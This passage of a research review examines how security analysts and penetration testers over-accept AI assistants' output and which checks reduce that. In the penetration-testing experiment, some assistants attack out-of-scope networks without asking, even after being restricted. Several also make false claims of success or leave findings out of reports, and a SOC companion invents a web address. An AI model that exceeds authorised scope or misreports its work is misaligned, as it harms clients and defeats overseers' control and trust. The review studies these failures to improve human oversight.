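Participants switched from a correct answer to the assistant's wrong one in eight cases, three involving phishing and five involving intrusions. Such switches are over-reliance in the strict sense. In 28 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice, and in 14 they ignored good advice and stayed wrong. Rejecting good advice was therefore the more common mistake, though good advice was also much more common than bad.

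There were only eight cases partly because the assistants gave few wrong answers. GPT-4 misclassified the traffic in about six of the 48 intrusion sessions. If the five reversals came from those sessions, people who received wrong advice on that task almost always followed it. On the phishing task, about 12 of the 138 replies were wrong, but people gave up a right answer only three times. They may have found it easier to stick to their own answer about an email, which anyone can read, than about a table of network measurements.

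People were more likely to follow the phishing assistant when it sounded definite. The regression by Tariq and colleagues implies that a definite reply raised the odds of acceptance almost fivefold. One participant, who was unsure of the subject, said the AI had "(easily)" convinced them to change their mind. Another still judged some traffic to be an intrusion after the assistant called it normal, because its explanation also pointed out values that looked suspicious. A tester can look for similar contradictions, but a more capable model will probably produce fewer of them.

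Tariq and colleagues had also instructed the assistants not to agree with users too readily, because overly agreeable models had swayed people's decisions in pilot studies. A chatbot without that instruction might do less to challenge a mistaken user.

### A companion in a working SOC

Laboratory participants know they are being tested, and no colleagues will read their reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied analysts at work. Two doctoral students joined a university's SOC as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI companion there. It gathers evidence about an alert from the SOC's systems and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it.

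Banstola and colleagues compared the companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 alerts. Six analysts contributed, but three of them handled 100 of the alerts. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but kept the companion's verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Measuring reliance by the amount of copied text would therefore have overestimated how often analysts accepted the companion's judgement.

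Most of the differences in verdict came from alerts that the companion labelled uncertain. It gave 40 alerts that label, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same pattern, a connection that often looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students experiment on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the companion's tools could have provided that information.

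The companion and the analyst contradicted each other outright on seven alerts, all of which the companion had called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged the companion clearly wrong on one of them, because it had treated a malware sample that the alert cited only as background as if it were on the university's computer. They regarded the other six as judgement calls. Several depended on whether an attempted connection that the firewall had already blocked should still count as malicious.

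Nobody independently established who was right on the remaining alerts, so the study cannot provide an error rate for the analysts or the companion. The analysts often overruled the companion when it raised or left open the possibility of an attack, but the published totals imply that they closed as benign all 38 alerts that it called benign. They may have been right to do so, since most alerts are false alarms and they may have checked the evidence. But the data would look the same if some of the 38 were real attacks that the analysts missed.

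The analysts did not trust the companion blindly, and hardly used it until the researchers added screenshots of the sources behind its claims. One analyst asked about the source of a suspicious web address in a draft and found that the companion had made it up. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of vigilance. That is fair for that analyst, but one caught invention is little evidence of how many an analyst would miss. On 26 alerts, analysts also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty. They may have known enough to settle the question, but a later reader of the report would not know there had been any doubt.

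By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project, in which researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and saw staff move from scepticism to sustained use of AI tools they had helped develop. Both projects found heavy use, but neither included a comparison with unaided work that could show whether people accepted more errors as a result.

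### Practitioners' fears about checking

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and three red team members. In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating on a list of five risks, which also included hallucinations and leaks of confidential data. The researchers supplied the list, so some participants might not have raised over-reliance unprompted.

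Their main worry was that an analyst would believe a wrong answer and miss an attack. Before language models, SOC staff had complained mainly about losing time to false alarms. Many of those interviewed now wanted models to err towards raising too many alarms and leave the final check to people. Bono's results partly support that preference, since false "malicious" verdicts had little effect on analysts' judgement, while false "not malicious" verdicts had a large effect. The extra alarms would still take time to check, and an analyst with too many may check each one less carefully.

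One SOC manager predicted how people might gradually stop checking a language model's output. They get good results from it in daily life, start using it at work, and "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier". They then skip it again and gradually leave more decisions to the model without noticing. This closely matches the "learned carelessness" that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, but the manager was not reporting an actual case. A few practitioners gave more direct evidence by admitting that they did not always verify a model's output. People tend to under-report this, so the true number may be higher.

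Practitioners also notice many AI errors. Help Net Security's *best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals by the training organisation SANS. Of these, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that turned out to be wrong. Such experience might keep analysts alert. But a survey can include only the errors that someone noticed, and the interviewees feared errors that go unnoticed.

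Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. Others thought junior staff benefit most from an assistant. If both groups are right, the junior staff who benefit most cannot reliably tell when the assistant is wrong.

### Reverse engineers who could not run the program

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested how much novice and expert reverse engineers gain from a language model's help. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two unfamiliar programs, one with a model and one without, and the program they had help with was chosen at random. The model could summarise code, suggest meaningful names for its parts, look for security weaknesses and answer questions in a chat box. Participants chose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024.

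The programs resembled competition challenges, but participants had to explain in writing how someone could retrieve a flag instead of retrieving it themselves. They could read the code but not run it, so they could not quickly check whether an explanation was right. Two researchers graded each explanation out of eight. Basque and colleagues then divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

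With the model's help, novices' rate rose by about 98%, to a level that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The experts' rate did not change significantly. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that aided novices equalled experts. This rate also combines speed and understanding, so a novice could improve it by reaching the same score sooner, which would be useful at work but would not require an expert's knowledge.

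The model helped most with well-known algorithms, which participants dealt with up to 2.4 times as fast because it could recognise them from their structure. It did worse on large or novel code, and Basque and colleagues report that this hurt people who relied on it too much. False output also harmed some experts, notably false output about weaknesses in the code. A reverse engineer can waste time investigating a weakness that does not exist, as a penetration tester can by following an assistant's false lead.

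The names that participants gave to parts of the program may help explain how the model could speed up the work without deepening their understanding. Participants who restored more names, comments and other details by hand tended to understand the program better. Details that the model restored showed no such relationship, and most were unhelpful. Perhaps people have to work out what code does before they can name it, much as Layton's pilots looked closely at a storm when they had to draw the next leg themselves. Or people who already understand a program may name more of it. Either way, sensible names are weak evidence that the person reading the code understands it.

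The experiment measured how well people performed overall without the model, but not how often they made particular mistakes without it. The researchers also did not plant wrong suggestions and count how often people accepted them. The harm to experts implies that at least some of them accepted false output or lost time to it. The novices' results show that a model that is sometimes wrong can still be a large net benefit.

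### Competition players who learn at once

Competition players know they have succeeded as soon as they find the flag, whereas the reverse engineers had no immediate signal of success. Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in an AI-assisted competition and analysed 2,299 messages. Players delegated more to the AI under time pressure, and weaker players prompted it repeatedly. Participants trusted AI less after using it than before.

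These findings don't establish over-acceptance. Delegating more as time runs out can be sensible, because players have less time to check answers and the game will reject wrong ones anyway. A weak player who keeps asking has presumably noticed that the previous answer did not work, but doesn't know enough to redirect the AI or carry on without it. This dependence wastes time, but it differs from believing a false answer.

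The fall in trust suggests that people learn from failures they can see. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, wrong answers did not significantly lower people's confidence, but nothing in the questions showed that the answers were wrong.

### Expertise, feedback and the spread of an error

The studies differ in several respects at once, so a comparison between them can suggest causes but not isolate them.

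| Group | Could the task itself expose an error? | Could an error affect later work? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts sorting emails | No | No, each email stood alone | Over-acceptance of false "not malicious" verdicts |
| Beginners judging emails and traffic | No | No, each case stood alone | Eight right answers abandoned for wrong advice |
| Experienced analysts with a companion | Seldom | Yes, within one alert | Heavy use, no unaided baseline |
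| Novice and expert reverse engineers | Not by running the program | Yes, within one program | Large gain for novices, some harm to experts |
| Competition players | Yes, through the flag | Yes, within one challenge | Heavy use, lower trust afterwards |

The clearest over-acceptance occurred in tasks where participants got no sign that an answer was wrong. This fits the prediction that testers will accept a false verdict more readily than a step that visibly fails, but it doesn't strongly confirm it, because the studies that used those tasks were also the best designed to detect over-acceptance. Nobody has given two groups the same security task and varied only how soon they learned of the AI's mistakes.

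The two experiments with isolated cases may also understate the harm to work that builds on earlier conclusions. Bono's analysts judged each email separately, so a mistake on one did not carry over to the next. A reverse engineer who accepts a false summary of one function may misread every function that depends on it. The companion's error about the malware sample spread in this way, from one misread reference to a verdict on the whole alert, until an analyst rejected it.

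Expertise protects less consistently than the practitioners hoped. The analysts who missed almost half of the wrongly cleared attacks were professionals. In Bono's trial, first-year analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others, which he attributes to junior staff spending more of their day on reported emails. Recent practice at the task may therefore matter more than years in the profession. For a tester, that would mean experience with the kind of system under test, which even a senior tester may lack.

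The university analysts overruled their companion so often because they knew what was normal on their own network. A penetration tester is usually an outsider who stays for a week or two. The tester may know far more about attacks than those analysts did, but not know whether an odd user account or a missing log is normal for this client. The tester then has little independent knowledge with which to check the assistant's explanation, and may have to ask the client.

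## What happened when penetration testers worked with a GenAI assistant?

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published an experiment that covered a tester's whole job, not just parts of it such as sorting phishing emails or reading unfamiliar code. Testers attacked a practice network for eight hours, with or without a GenAI assistant. Those with an assistant found many more weaknesses but were also much more likely to go outside the scope of the test. The researchers also surveyed testers about their usual work.

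### What testers say about their own checking

Of the 167 survey respondents, 159 had used a tool built on a language model for penetration testing in the previous year. Among these users, 74.8% said they substantially verified the tool's output before basing further testing on it. Most also said they had to step in, usually at key decision points, while 13.2% reported no intervention.

Testers used assistants more than they trusted them. For post-exploitation and attack-chain extension, which includes privilege escalation, 81.9% of those who answered used an assistant in more than a quarter of cases. Only 38.4% thought it could do this work alone or with limited checking. This modest trust does not guarantee careful checking, because automation bias can occur even when people don't trust an aid too much. Skitka's students also followed wrong instructions from an aid that they rated as less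 accurate than it was.

The 74.8% figure is hard to interpret because people tend to overstate how much they check. The question also covered only output that testers used as a basis for further work, such as attack code or a judgement that a weakness exists. A verdict that no route to higher privileges remains usually leads to no further work, so a tester could truthfully report substantial verification without ever questioning such a verdict.

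Respondents reported different problems depending on how much they delegated. Of the 60 who mainly used goal-level delegation, 43.3% named departures from the scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, compared with 5.6% of those who used the assistant only locally. One respondent said that the limits can disappear when a long session forces the tool to compress its record of earlier instructions.

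By contrast, only 18.3% of goal-level delegators named attack code that did not work as a problem, compared with 37% to 39% in the other three groups. Respondents could choose only two problems, so a rise in one category tends to lower the others. But goal-level delegators were also the most likely to report few or no problems (15%, compared with at most 5.6% elsewhere). Perhaps their agents repaired failed steps before anyone saw them, which would fit the idea that delegation hides failures. Or perhaps people delegate more when their tools already work well.

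### More weaknesses and deeper access

Yu and colleagues matched 40 testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an assistant. In each group, 13 of the 20 testers had at least sustained experience of independent testing. All 40 testers received an entry address and a written scope, but no description of the network. The network had an outer zone that testers could reach from the start and three internal networks behind a firewall. Experts then decided which reported findings were valid and how serious they were.

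| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per tester, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per tester, median | 14 | 2 |
| High or critical findings per tester, mean | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who acted outside the scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Attempted actions outside the scope, total | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the assistant had both more findings and a higher score, which depended on the findings' severity. But the highest-scoring tester worked without the assistant.

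All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer zone, but the groups' results differed when they tried to go further. Testers who got inside had findings on about eight systems on average, with or without an assistant. The assistant therefore broadened tests mainly by helping more testers get inside. Getting inside resembles privilege escalation in that the tester has some access and needs more, but it involves reaching another network rather than gaining higher rights on one machine.

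The testers without an assistant provide a baseline for missed routes. Seventeen of those 20 had no findings on internal systems, compared with seven of the 20 with an assistant. Even if the assisted testers accepted some wrong verdicts, they failed to find a way in far less often.

Together, the testers without an assistant made 16 findings that none of the testers with one made, 11 of them high or critical. Twelve of the 13 testers who got inside with an assistant used the same entry point. Two testers without an assistant got in by another route, which none of the assisted testers managed to use. Only one assistant tried that route, and it did so because the tester told it to.

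All the assistants ran on the same model, so they may have steered testers towards the same options, as the computer's suggestion steered some of Layton's pilots towards one route. But testers who already have access have little reason to look for another way in, and chance could easily have turned two successes out of 20 into none. If the effect is real, a client who hires a second tester with the same assistant may get a less independent opinion than expected.

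Yu and colleagues also let an agent attack the network on its own. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none on internal systems. They see this as a sign that people and assistants together can make progress that neither easily makes alone. But the agent ran only once, and about a third of the assisted testers also failed to reach internal systems, so an agent as capable as the assisted testers could have failed on a single attempt.

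### How testers came to leave the scope

Four testers accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope attempts, with between 85 and 133 each. Excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with an assistant still went out of scope, compared with two of 16 without one. The number of testers is a better measure than the number of attempts because an agent can make dozens of attempts after a single decision.

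Assisted testers did more work and got further, which gave them more opportunities to go out of scope, but this probably doesn't fully explain why they did so more often. They made under three times as many valid findings as unassisted testers but over 60 times as many out-of-scope attempts. At least two of the 15 testers who went out of scope had no findings on internal systems, and the agent that worked alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without gaining access to those systems.

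The increase from 10% to 75% of testers is the largest harm in the experiment, but it does not measure how often testers accepted bad proposals. The tester who picked an unauthorised network from the assistant's options did accept a bad proposal. This was a commission error because the tester could have checked the written scope.

In other cases, the assistant acted without proposing anything first. One tester asked it to test connections to two authorised networks, and it discovered a third, out-of-scope network and tested that too without asking. Another tester had explicitly restricted it to authorised networks, but it went beyond them unprompted. These testers could have prevented the actions only by watching closely enough to interrupt. If they had time to interrupt but were not watching, they were complacent. If the action was over before anyone could have read about it, they had no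 contrary evidence to consult and so showed no bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense.

The prediction that out-of-scope steps would often get past testers was therefore correct, but partly for a different reason. The expected reason was that testers would read a proposal and fail to notice that it broke the rules, but sometimes they had no proposal to read.

In the survey, 85% of respondents thought people should stay involved even if an assistant could do all the technical work, and their most common reason was to control risk and keep to safety limits. All 15 assisted testers who left the scope had a person in that role, so Yu and colleagues want technical limits as well. The practice network was isolated, so testers may have kept to the scope less carefully than they would for a client, but this applied to both groups and cannot explain the difference between them.

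### Verdicts that testers accepted or questioned

Testers seemed most likely to accept a GenAI error when it was a false conclusion that no route remained. The records contain one clear case of a tester who accepted such a conclusion and stopped, and one of a tester who asked for a broader search and got inside.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often testers over-accept suggestions, and it is uncertain whether the first tester did. The network did have ways in, since 16 of the 40 testers found one. But most testers without an assistant never found one, so this tester might also have failed alone. Accepting such a verdict is also more reasonable ten minutes before the end than with half the day left.

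The tester who accepted the verdict did better at keeping the assistant within scope. That tester forbade it to test out-of-scope targets it had identified, and it complied. For the tester who questioned the verdict, the assistant at first refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. A person's response to one kind of error may therefore be a poor guide to how they will handle another.

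Other testers questioned smaller judgements. Two prompted the assistant to recheck things it had already observed. One review confirmed a weakness that the assistant could exploit, and the other uncovered an additional service.

The clearest episode of privilege escalation began when a tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than expected and asked the assistant to investigate. The assistant diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and eventually gained the highest level of rights on an internal machine. The tester noticed the problem from experience of how long such attacks usually take, and did not need to know what was normal for this client. Expertise in attacks can therefore help an outsider check an assistant, at least when the assistant's behaviour shows some sign of trouble.

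Sometimes the assistant corrected the tester. In one run, it pointed out that the tester had misread information about how the networks were connected, and the tester changed the tests that followed.

### Claims of success in the reports

False claims of success seemed likely to go undetected unless somebody reproduced the result. One tester tried to reproduce a reported success using the assistant's code and failed. The tester told the assistant, which then corrected the code and the technical details in its report. Another tester asked the assistant to review its own report, and it found inconsistencies, reran the test and revised the report.

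Claims that nobody questioned could reach the reviewers unchanged, as happened when one assistant described the suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover. In another case, a tester's report said stolen login details had come from one machine, although the supporting evidence showed they came from another. The weakness was real, but a client who followed the report would have looked for it in the wrong place. That tester had one of the higher scores in the experiment, so a productive test can still lead to a badly checked report.

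Assistants also left valid findings out of draft reports. When two testers asked whether their drafts were complete, the assistant checked its records each time and found results it had omitted. Testers who did not ask could have lost findings this way, which would be an omission error at the end of the test. If several did, the average of 15.3 findings understates what the assisted testers discovered.

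Checking a report can take considerable work. The 20 assisted tests left 2,250 files of records, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several of them. A reviewer had to piece together what the assistant did, what the system returned and which claim this supported. A tester who had delegated the work and not followed it closely would have to do a similar amount of checking, and would have to do it close to the deadline.

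### Why the rejected findings do not measure automation bias

The reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that testers with an assistant submitted. This figure alone does not show that testers accepted a false claim from the assistant in a quarter of cases. Yu and colleagues do not give the rejection rate for testers without an assistant, but it can be calculated from their totals.

| | With assistant | Without assistant |
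|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 411 | 139 |
| Findings accepted (mean per tester × 20) | 306 | 112 |
| Findings rejected | 105 | 27 |
| Share rejected | 25.5% | 19.4% |

Yu and colleagues report a 173% increase in accepted findings, which matches the rise from 112 to 306, although the averages in the paper are rounded.

People working alone had nearly a fifth of their findings rejected. At that rate, reviewers would have rejected about 80 of the assisted group's 411 findings. They rejected 105, only about 25 more, and even that excess may be due to chance. If the findings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 15% of the time. Findings by the same tester are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

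Reviewers also excluded findings that were not independent of one another, such as one weakness reported as two, so a rejected finding does not necessarily contain a false claim. Testers who write long reports with an assistant's help may split one weakness into two more often without believing anything untrue.

Rejection rates also vary widely between studies. Reviewers rejected two of the 71 findings (3%) from the ten professionals tested by Lin and colleagues, and one of those two was a duplicate. The rate for unassisted testers here was 19%, about 16 points higher than the professionals' rate but only about 6.5 points below the assisted testers' 25.5%. The two studies had different networks, testers and reviewers, and it is not clear whether the professionals used AI. But the comparison suggests that how researchers define and review findings can affect rejection rates more than whether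 the tester had an assistant.

These results don't show that testers caught the assistant's false claims. The two groups could have had similar rejection rates for different reasons, with more duplicated findings in one and more unproven successes in the other. Breaking down the 105 and 27 rejections by reason would be more informative than either percentage.

Reviewers rejected about five findings per assisted tester and between one and two per unassisted tester. This number matters to the client as well as the rejection rate, because somebody has to examine each finding before the client spends money on repairs.

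### How often testers approved, checked and corrected

All 20 assisted testers began by delegating the whole test to the assistant and giving it the goals and scope. They then intervened 1,131 times in total. The median tester intervened 44 times, or about once every 11 minutes. Yu and colleagues classified the interventions by purpose, and a single intervention could have several purposes.

| Type of intervention | Count | What it included |
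|---|---|---|
| Steering | 544 | Choosing or changing a target, method or next step |
| Constraining | 243 | Setting limits, or stopping work in progress |
| Informing | 196 | Supplying observations, results or background |
| Approving | 193 | Accepting a proposal, or letting work continue |
| Checking | 146 | Asking for an update, an explanation or verification |
| Correcting | 40 | Pointing out an error or inconsistency |

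Testers approved the assistant's proposals nearly five times as often as they corrected them. This ratio doesn't establish automation bias, because nobody graded the quality of the proposals. If most were good, a perfectly careful tester would have produced a similar ratio.

The categories are also poorly suited to measuring whether testers over-accept suggestions. A request for a status update counts as checking, even if the tester believes whatever comes back, but the table doesn't record a tester silently comparing the output with the evidence. Acceptance is just as hard to count. The researchers could class choosing one of the assistant's suggested next steps as steering, and letting an agent continue without typing anything did not count as an intervention.

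When the assistant paused for an answer, testers steered it about twice as often as they approved. This was true of 17 of the 20 testers, so most did more than agree to whatever came next. But some of them steered by choosing from a list the assistant had written, so they made the decision without setting the options.

Testers intervened most often during post-exploitation and attack-chain extension, with 346 interventions from 18 of the testers. Steering made up 39.6% of these and constraining 29.2%, compared with about 52% and 18% in all other activities combined, as calculated from the totals. Testers were therefore more inclined to set limits or stop the assistant once they had access to build on, which suggests some awareness of the risks at that stage. Yu and colleagues do not give figures for approving, checking or correcting during this activity, so we cannot tell from the records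 whether testers examined proposals more carefully there.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher (correlation 0.70). Closer supervision may have improved the results, but a test that is going well also presents more decisions, so the number of interventions alone doesn't show what they achieved. One tester scored 12 with 14 interventions and another scored 135 with 83, although their assistants processed about the same amount of text. A third scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but that tester's assistant processed about three times as much text.

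### Limits of the survey and the experiment

The survey mainly describes Chinese practice, since 160 of the 167 responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. Respondents also volunteered through security communities, which may have attracted people interested in AI. There is some evidence that heavy use is not limited to China. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports research by CREST, an industry body that accredits testing companies. In that research, 81% of providers of threat-led tests, which imitate particular kinds of real attacker, had moved beyond experimenting with AI. These providers gave AI only limited autonomy, whereas 38% of the users in the survey worked chiefly by goal-level delegation, so the scope problems that accompany this way of working may be less common among the CREST providers.

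The experiment used one practice network and one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) released it in September and describes it as the smallest model in its new family. However, The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that it led every listed rival on a cybersecurity benchmark in the company's own table. Another model might stay within scope more reliably or give up sooner.

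Two studies from the research organisation RAND suggest that results can depend heavily on the tool. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 lower-skilled participants and models from 2025. AI access generally did not significantly improve participants' success at completing a whole attack, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to a coding agent with newer models, which solved each in under an hour with little guidance. The large gains among assisted testers may therefore depend on having a capable agent. The out-of-scope actions that nobody proposed or approved may too, because a chatbot that only answers questions cannot test a forbidden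 network by itself.

Neither the survey nor the experiment has a separate result for privilege escalation, so many of the 346 interventions during post-exploitation and attack-chain extension may have been unrelated to gaining higher rights on a single system.

Yu and colleagues did not plant wrong suggestions, which is the most serious limitation for studying over-acceptance. They wanted to learn how assistants change penetration testing, and random assignment lets them compare outcomes with and without an assistant. But calculating how often testers accept wrong suggestions requires knowing how many they received, including those they rejected without comment. Experts who know the network may be able to recover part of the answer by grading the suggestions in the 106,593 log entries. That would show how often testers accepted wrong suggestions, though not how often they would have made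 the same mistakes without the assistant.

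## Which checks reduce over-acceptance?

Yu and colleagues did not assign testers to particular checks on the assistant's output, so their evidence on remedies consists of individual cases. The controlled experiments come from flight simulators, process control and online studies. A good check helps people tell wrong advice from right without taking more time or money than the tester or client will accept. Fewer accepted errors would not be enough to recommend a check, because a tester who rejected every suggestion would accept no wrong ones but would also lose the good ones.

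### Training on the aid's failures

In the first life-support experiment by Manzey's group, some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. This made them significantly less complacent afterwards, although the researchers warned that such training might not remove complacency completely.

The protection may also be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced the missing alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors. They had apparently learned to distrust only the function that had failed.

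Another experiment in Skitka's report to NASA had the opposite result. 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43% of them. None of the training affected omission errors.

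The students flew straight after their training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with that conclusion because the training reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

The equivalent for testers would be practice on a network with known weaknesses, using an assistant that makes planted mistakes. If the benefit is as narrow as Bahner and colleagues found, the choice of mistakes matters. Testers already see many suggested steps fail at work, so the training should concentrate on false verdicts, unsupported claims of success and out-of-scope proposals. The main drawback is the effort of building the exercises and updating them as new models make different mistakes.

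### Accountability and a second person

A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested holding people accountable for accuracy, and Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites it as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a manager can create the feeling. Professional pilots may also have felt about as accountable as they could before the experiment began. Testers who have to defend their reports may already feel that accountable too.

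What testers are accountable for probably matters. A client who reads the report can challenge a false claim of success, but seldom learns of a missed escalation route. Testers could be held accountable for missed routes if they knew in advance that an auditor would re-examine a sample of the systems on which they had stopped looking. In the checking rule, a missed route would then have consequences for the tester as well as the client. The audit would take up an experienced person's time, and none of these experiments tried it with testers.

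In Skitka's experiment, students who flew with a second person made about as many omission and commission errors as students who flew alone. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot operated the joystick and buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the instruments. Skitka suggests that people may put in less effort when they share a task. In one earlier study, people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

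The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they too had a distraction from monitoring. A colleague whose only job is to review might do better, as people did in the 1993 experiment when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that a second penetration tester who watches the same screen while doing other work would add little. A second tester who examined part of the system before reading the assistant's conclusions would be a stronger check. That would take almost as much effort as testing that part twice, and Skitka's experiment does not show whether it would work.

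### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

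Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, others had to choose before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
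| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. People still did much worse than those without AI, so considerable over-acceptance remained. Forcing also did not noticeably improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. Forcing therefore suits decisions in which accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

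People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, as testers may well do.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when questions made them reason about a language model's answers.

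*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), is the closest experiment to reviewing an attack path. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of them. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither.

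Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. People who answered them accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions. However, they did not differ significantly from people who answered no questions, so the result does not show that asking them helps.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who answered the assumption questions reportedly had significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than people who answered none. But the analysis also reverses other raw results, such as whether people did better on faulty or faultless work. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have coded accuracy backwards in that analysis, in which case the questions did help.

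A tester could use the same approach by listing what a proposed attack path assumes, such as a software version or a right that the account has. Before reading the assistant's conclusion that no route remains, the tester could list the routes they expect it to have examined. Doing this for every step would be tedious, and an assistant that carries out many steps in a row doesn't stop to show each one. The checks would make more sense when the tester is about to stop searching or report a result.

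### Stated uncertainty

A tool can display its confidence in its advice, but people do not always make good use of this information. In Buçinca's experiment, one of the versions without forcing displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and this made no significant difference. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with help from an imperfect aid. Showing half of them the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit.

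Pharmer and colleagues had more success when they told people in advance which factors the aid considered. Seventy-two students who knew this followed the aid more, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study. But the aid had changed between the studies and now took a navigation rule into account, so the explanation may have caused only part of the improvement. The students also did better by accepting more advice, so the result is little evidence of how to make people reject bad advice.

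Statements of uncertainty seem to reduce reliance on language models, but it is less certain that they make people more discerning. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about an AI tool for questions on research literature, cites one lab study in which such statements reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but people generally got no better at relying on the model only when it was right, and some became more confident after relying on it badly.

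An assistant's confidence that no route remains is of little use if it cannot identify what it has overlooked. A list of what it examined, what it skipped and which commands failed would be more useful, because a tester who read it could judge how thorough the search was. Such information can also be lost before it reaches the next reader, as happened when the university analysts deleted their companion's statements of uncertainty.

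### Explanations that make checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats over-reliance as the result of people weighing effort against benefits. Across its five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that only makes a suggestion sound reasonable does not make it easier to check.

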